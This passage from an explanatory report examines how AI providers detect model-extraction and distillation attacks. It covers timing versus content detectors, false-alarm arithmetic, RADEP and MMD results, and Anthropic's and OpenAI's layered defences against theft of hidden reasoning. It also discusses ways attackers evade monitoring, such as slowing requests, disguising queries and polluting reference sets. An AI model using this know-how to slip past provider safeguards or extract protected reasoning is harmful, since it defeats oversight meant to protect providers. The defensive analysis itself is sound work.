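| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% | 100% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% |

The average of these five rates is 90.5%, but it depends on which shares the researchers chose. Small shares of attack queries are much harder to detect because the squared discrepancy is proportional to the square of the share. If a window containing only attack queries scores 0.6, a window with 10% attack queries scores 0.006 and one with 5% scores 0.0015.

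Larger windows improve detection because random variation in the score shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of queries. On five of the pairs, the detection rate for an attacker with a 5% share rose from 1.2% with 100 queries per window to 74.4% with 1,500. But if the attacker's share halves, the provider needs a window four times as large to detect the attacker equally well.

This makes it difficult to monitor all of a provider's traffic together. In the previous section's opening example, 100 hostile accounts added 200 requests to a daily total of 1 million, a share of 0.02%. Detecting that share as reliably as the tests detected a 5% share would take about 94 million queries, or three months of traffic. The reference set would also have to describe ordinary traffic almost perfectly for that whole period.

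### Harmless newcomers and polluted references

The 0.3% false-alarm rate comes from an easier problem than a real provider would face. Most of the ordinary queries came from public datasets of questions, film reviews, news and similar text. For each pair, the test queries came from the same source as the reference, so the detector never had to judge an honest customer asking about a new subject. A law firm that starts sending contracts to a general-purpose model could look as unusual as a distiller. In the WildChat tests described in the previous section, harmless benchmark runs caused this kind of false alarm.

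Even if the actual false-positive rate were 0.3%, most alarms would be false in the earlier example of 50 hostile accounts among 100,000. The detector would flag all 50 along with about 300 harmless ones, for a precision of 14%.

The reference set also has to be free of attack queries. When they made up 1% of it, the detection rate for windows containing 5% attack queries fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When they made up 5% of it, the detector flagged 62.7% of ordinary windows and almost none of the windows containing 5% attack queries, because those windows resembled the reference set more closely than ordinary traffic did.

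Attackers can also choose queries that look more ordinary, but this makes the copy less accurate. In a test with a classifier of film reviews, it reduced the detection rate at a 5% share from 84% to 70%, and the copy's accuracy fell from 76% to 67%. Guessing between positive and negative would be right about half the time. In windows with at least a 10% share, choosing ordinary-looking queries didn't help the attacker avoid detection at all.

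### A detector that uses both

Chakraborty, Ahamed and colleagues (2025), in *RADEP*, combined content and timing to protect image classifiers. For content, their system calculates how uncertain the classifier is about each query:

U = α₁(1 − P) + α₂H + α₃(1 − M) + α₄σ

P is the probability of the most likely class, H is the entropy of all the probabilities, and M is the gap between the top two. The last term, σ, measures how much the answer varies when the system randomly switches off parts of the network. The weights α come from validation data. A clear photo of a dog might get a probability of 98% for "dog", while an artificial picture on the border between dog and cat might get 50% for "dog" and 45% for "cat". The second picture has a higher U, and attackers often seek such borderline cases because they show where the classifier changes its answer.

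For timing, RADEP divides the queries into fixed intervals and looks for abnormal query rates or unusually low variance. It compares distributions with measures such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here q is the usual share of intervals in each category and p is the new share. Suppose an account is normally idle in 70% of minutes, lightly used in 20% and busy in 10%. If those shares change to 10%, 10% and 80%, D is 1.40. If the shares don't change, D is zero.

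Chakraborty and colleagues tested RADEP on four image datasets and three extraction attacks. Its detection accuracy ranged from 72.5% to 95.9%, and in all 12 cases it beat the better of two earlier defences by 2 to 3.5 percentage points. RADEP's detection and its other measures, such as adding noise to suspicious answers, together reduced the copies' accuracy by 4 to 26 points.

These results don't show whether timing helped. Chakraborty and colleagues say frequency and variance helped detect one of the attacks, but they didn't run the detector without them. They did separately test RADEP's special training of the classifier. The paper also doesn't give an interval length or describe when the attack and harmless queries arrived. If the researchers sent all the attack queries quickly, a rate test would have found them easily, even though a real attacker might send them slowly.

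Neither the MMD study nor the tests on WildChat included timing, so they can't show what it adds to the content of the queries. An experiment could measure this by running three versions of a detector on the same attacks, one using timing alone, one using content alone and one using both, all set to the same false-alarm rate. The main difficulty would be obtaining realistic arrival times, since most public collections of attack queries don't come from real campaigns.

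### When a second alarm helps

Timing adds most when the harmless accounts with unusual content have ordinary request rates. Of the 350 accounts that the MMD detector would flag, 50 are hostile and 300 are harmless, a precision of 14%. If the provider also requires a rate alarm that goes off for 90% of attackers and 1% of harmless accounts, whatever their content, 45 hostile and three harmless accounts remain, and precision rises to 94%.

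But, as with account age, the second signal helps less when the same harmless activity, such as a benchmark run, sets off both alarms. If a third of the 300 harmless accounts were running benchmarks, those 100 would remain flagged and precision would be only 31%. The provider would still miss five attackers while clearing far fewer harmless accounts.

The provider could instead act on either alarm, which can catch more attackers but produces more false alarms. With the same 1% rate and independent alarms, it would flag about 1,300 harmless accounts to catch the 50 attackers, all of whom the content detector had already found. This makes more sense when each detector misses attacks that the other catches. For guessing attacks, the share of guesses that fail may be a better second signal than either.

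### The defences that Anthropic and OpenAI describe

The Tribune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's defences against distillation have three layers. The first controls how data about Claude's reasoning moves between accounts. The second is a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract this reasoning. The third restricts persistent abusers through the bans, usage caps and charges described earlier.

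The first layer doesn't depend on recognising an attacker. If an account can't use reasoning data that another account obtained, an attacker gains no advantage by slowing down. The classifier is based on what a request is meant to obtain, so slowing down shouldn't help much against it either. Usage caps are the only measure on this list that clearly depends on the number of requests.

The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes Anthropic as calling the safety system about as robust as the one that stops Claude from helping to build bioweapons. Anthropic's false-positive figure of under 0.1% can't be compared directly with the MMD detector's 0.3%, which is the share of 1,500-query windows wrongly flagged.

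Anthropic estimates that its new methods have cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. It also told reporters that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. That is also a cut of 90 to 99%, so both figures probably describe the same measurement. If so, the estimate covers only reasoning tokens, and distillers' collection of Claude's ordinary answers may have fallen by less.

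These figures are Anthropic's own and cover all the layers together, so they don't show how much rate monitoring contributed. The reduction is also hard for the company to measure, because it can count only the extraction it recognises, and a distiller who evaded detection would look like one who had stopped.

Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation and says its defences turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic.

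OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a similar mix of model training, classifiers, API restrictions and investigations into coordinated accounts. In an internal test, automated attackers tried to recover reasoning a model had generated for an earlier prompt. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. Both the model and the safeguards changed between the tests, and the tests measured the theft of hidden reasoning, not how well OpenAI detects unusual query rates.

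### Cost and speed

Monitoring timing takes far fewer resources than monitoring content, mainly because the provider has little to store. The table compares two timing methods from earlier sections with the two content detectors.

| Method | Kept for each account | Earliest alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Moving average of counts | one number | after one window |
| Pacing rule for OpenAI requests | an hour of request times | after 31 requests |
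| PRADA | 1 to 30 MB of images, after 6,000 queries | after about 100 queries |
| MMD detector | about 2.3 MB for 1,500 queries | after a full window |

For 100,000 accounts, the moving averages would fit in less than a megabyte, while PRADA could need up to 3 terabytes. The figure for the MMD detector assumes that the provider stores 384 numbers per query, which is how many the study's small language model produces.

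A simple content detector can run with little computing power. In the MMD study, processing 300 windows of 1,500 queries took under seven minutes, including setup. More capable classifiers need more computing power. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes one that read both sides of a conversation to catch jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety rules. It more than halved successful jailbreaks in human testing but increased the computing required by 50%.

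Anthropic reduced the compute required by using two stages. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more compute. The first stage can raise more false alarms because its flags don't block the user. The classifier for distillation also has two stages, though they may not work the same way.

A provider could use timing as an even cheaper first stage by reading only the requests of the busiest 10% of accounts. This would cut the cost of reading by far less than 90%, because the busiest accounts send most of the traffic. The provider would also never read the requests of a slow attacker. Timing is therefore more useful for deciding which accounts' requests to read first than for deciding which to ignore.

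Content detectors aren't necessarily slower to raise an alarm. The MMD detector caught nearly all pure attack windows, even with only 100 queries per window. An account sending 860 requests a day, the average on Alibaba's busiest day, would fill such a window in under three hours. At Xiaomi's average of 13 a day, it would take about eight days, and a window of 1,500 would take almost four months. The query rate therefore affects how soon a content detector can raise an alarm, even if the detector doesn't use timing data.

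### Privacy and purpose

Some providers promise business customers not to store their prompts, but they can still keep request times. If another company reports a campaign months later, these providers can check whether their own traffic rose or fell on the same dates. Providers can also share request counts with each other more easily than prompts.

A provider that doesn't store prompts can still use a classifier that judges one request at a time, scoring each prompt as it arrives and keeping only the score. PRADA is harder to reconcile with a promise not to store prompts because it has to keep earlier queries. The MMD detector can discard the text but needs the list of numbers that represents each query, which still reveals roughly what the query was about. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* recommends that providers limit how much data they keep and for how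 long, have people review enforcement decisions, and give customers a clear way to appeal.

Request times can also reveal private information, such as when someone works, sleeps or goes on holiday, but they don't reveal a patient's symptoms or a company's unreleased code.

The main weakness of timing is that it reveals little about a user's purpose. Content can reveal more, since requests for Claude's hidden reasoning have few innocent explanations. But many distillation prompts ask for ordinary work, like the data-analysis prompt that Anthropic found suspicious only because it was sent so many times.

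Even harmless answers can be valuable to a distiller. OpenAI warns that a model trained on another model's help with coding and defensive security may learn skills that are also useful for attacks. To a provider, those requests would look like they came from a programmer fixing bugs. To find out whether the customer is also training a model on the answers, the provider would need evidence from outside the query log, such as the customer's explanation or a rival model that behaves suspiciously like its own.
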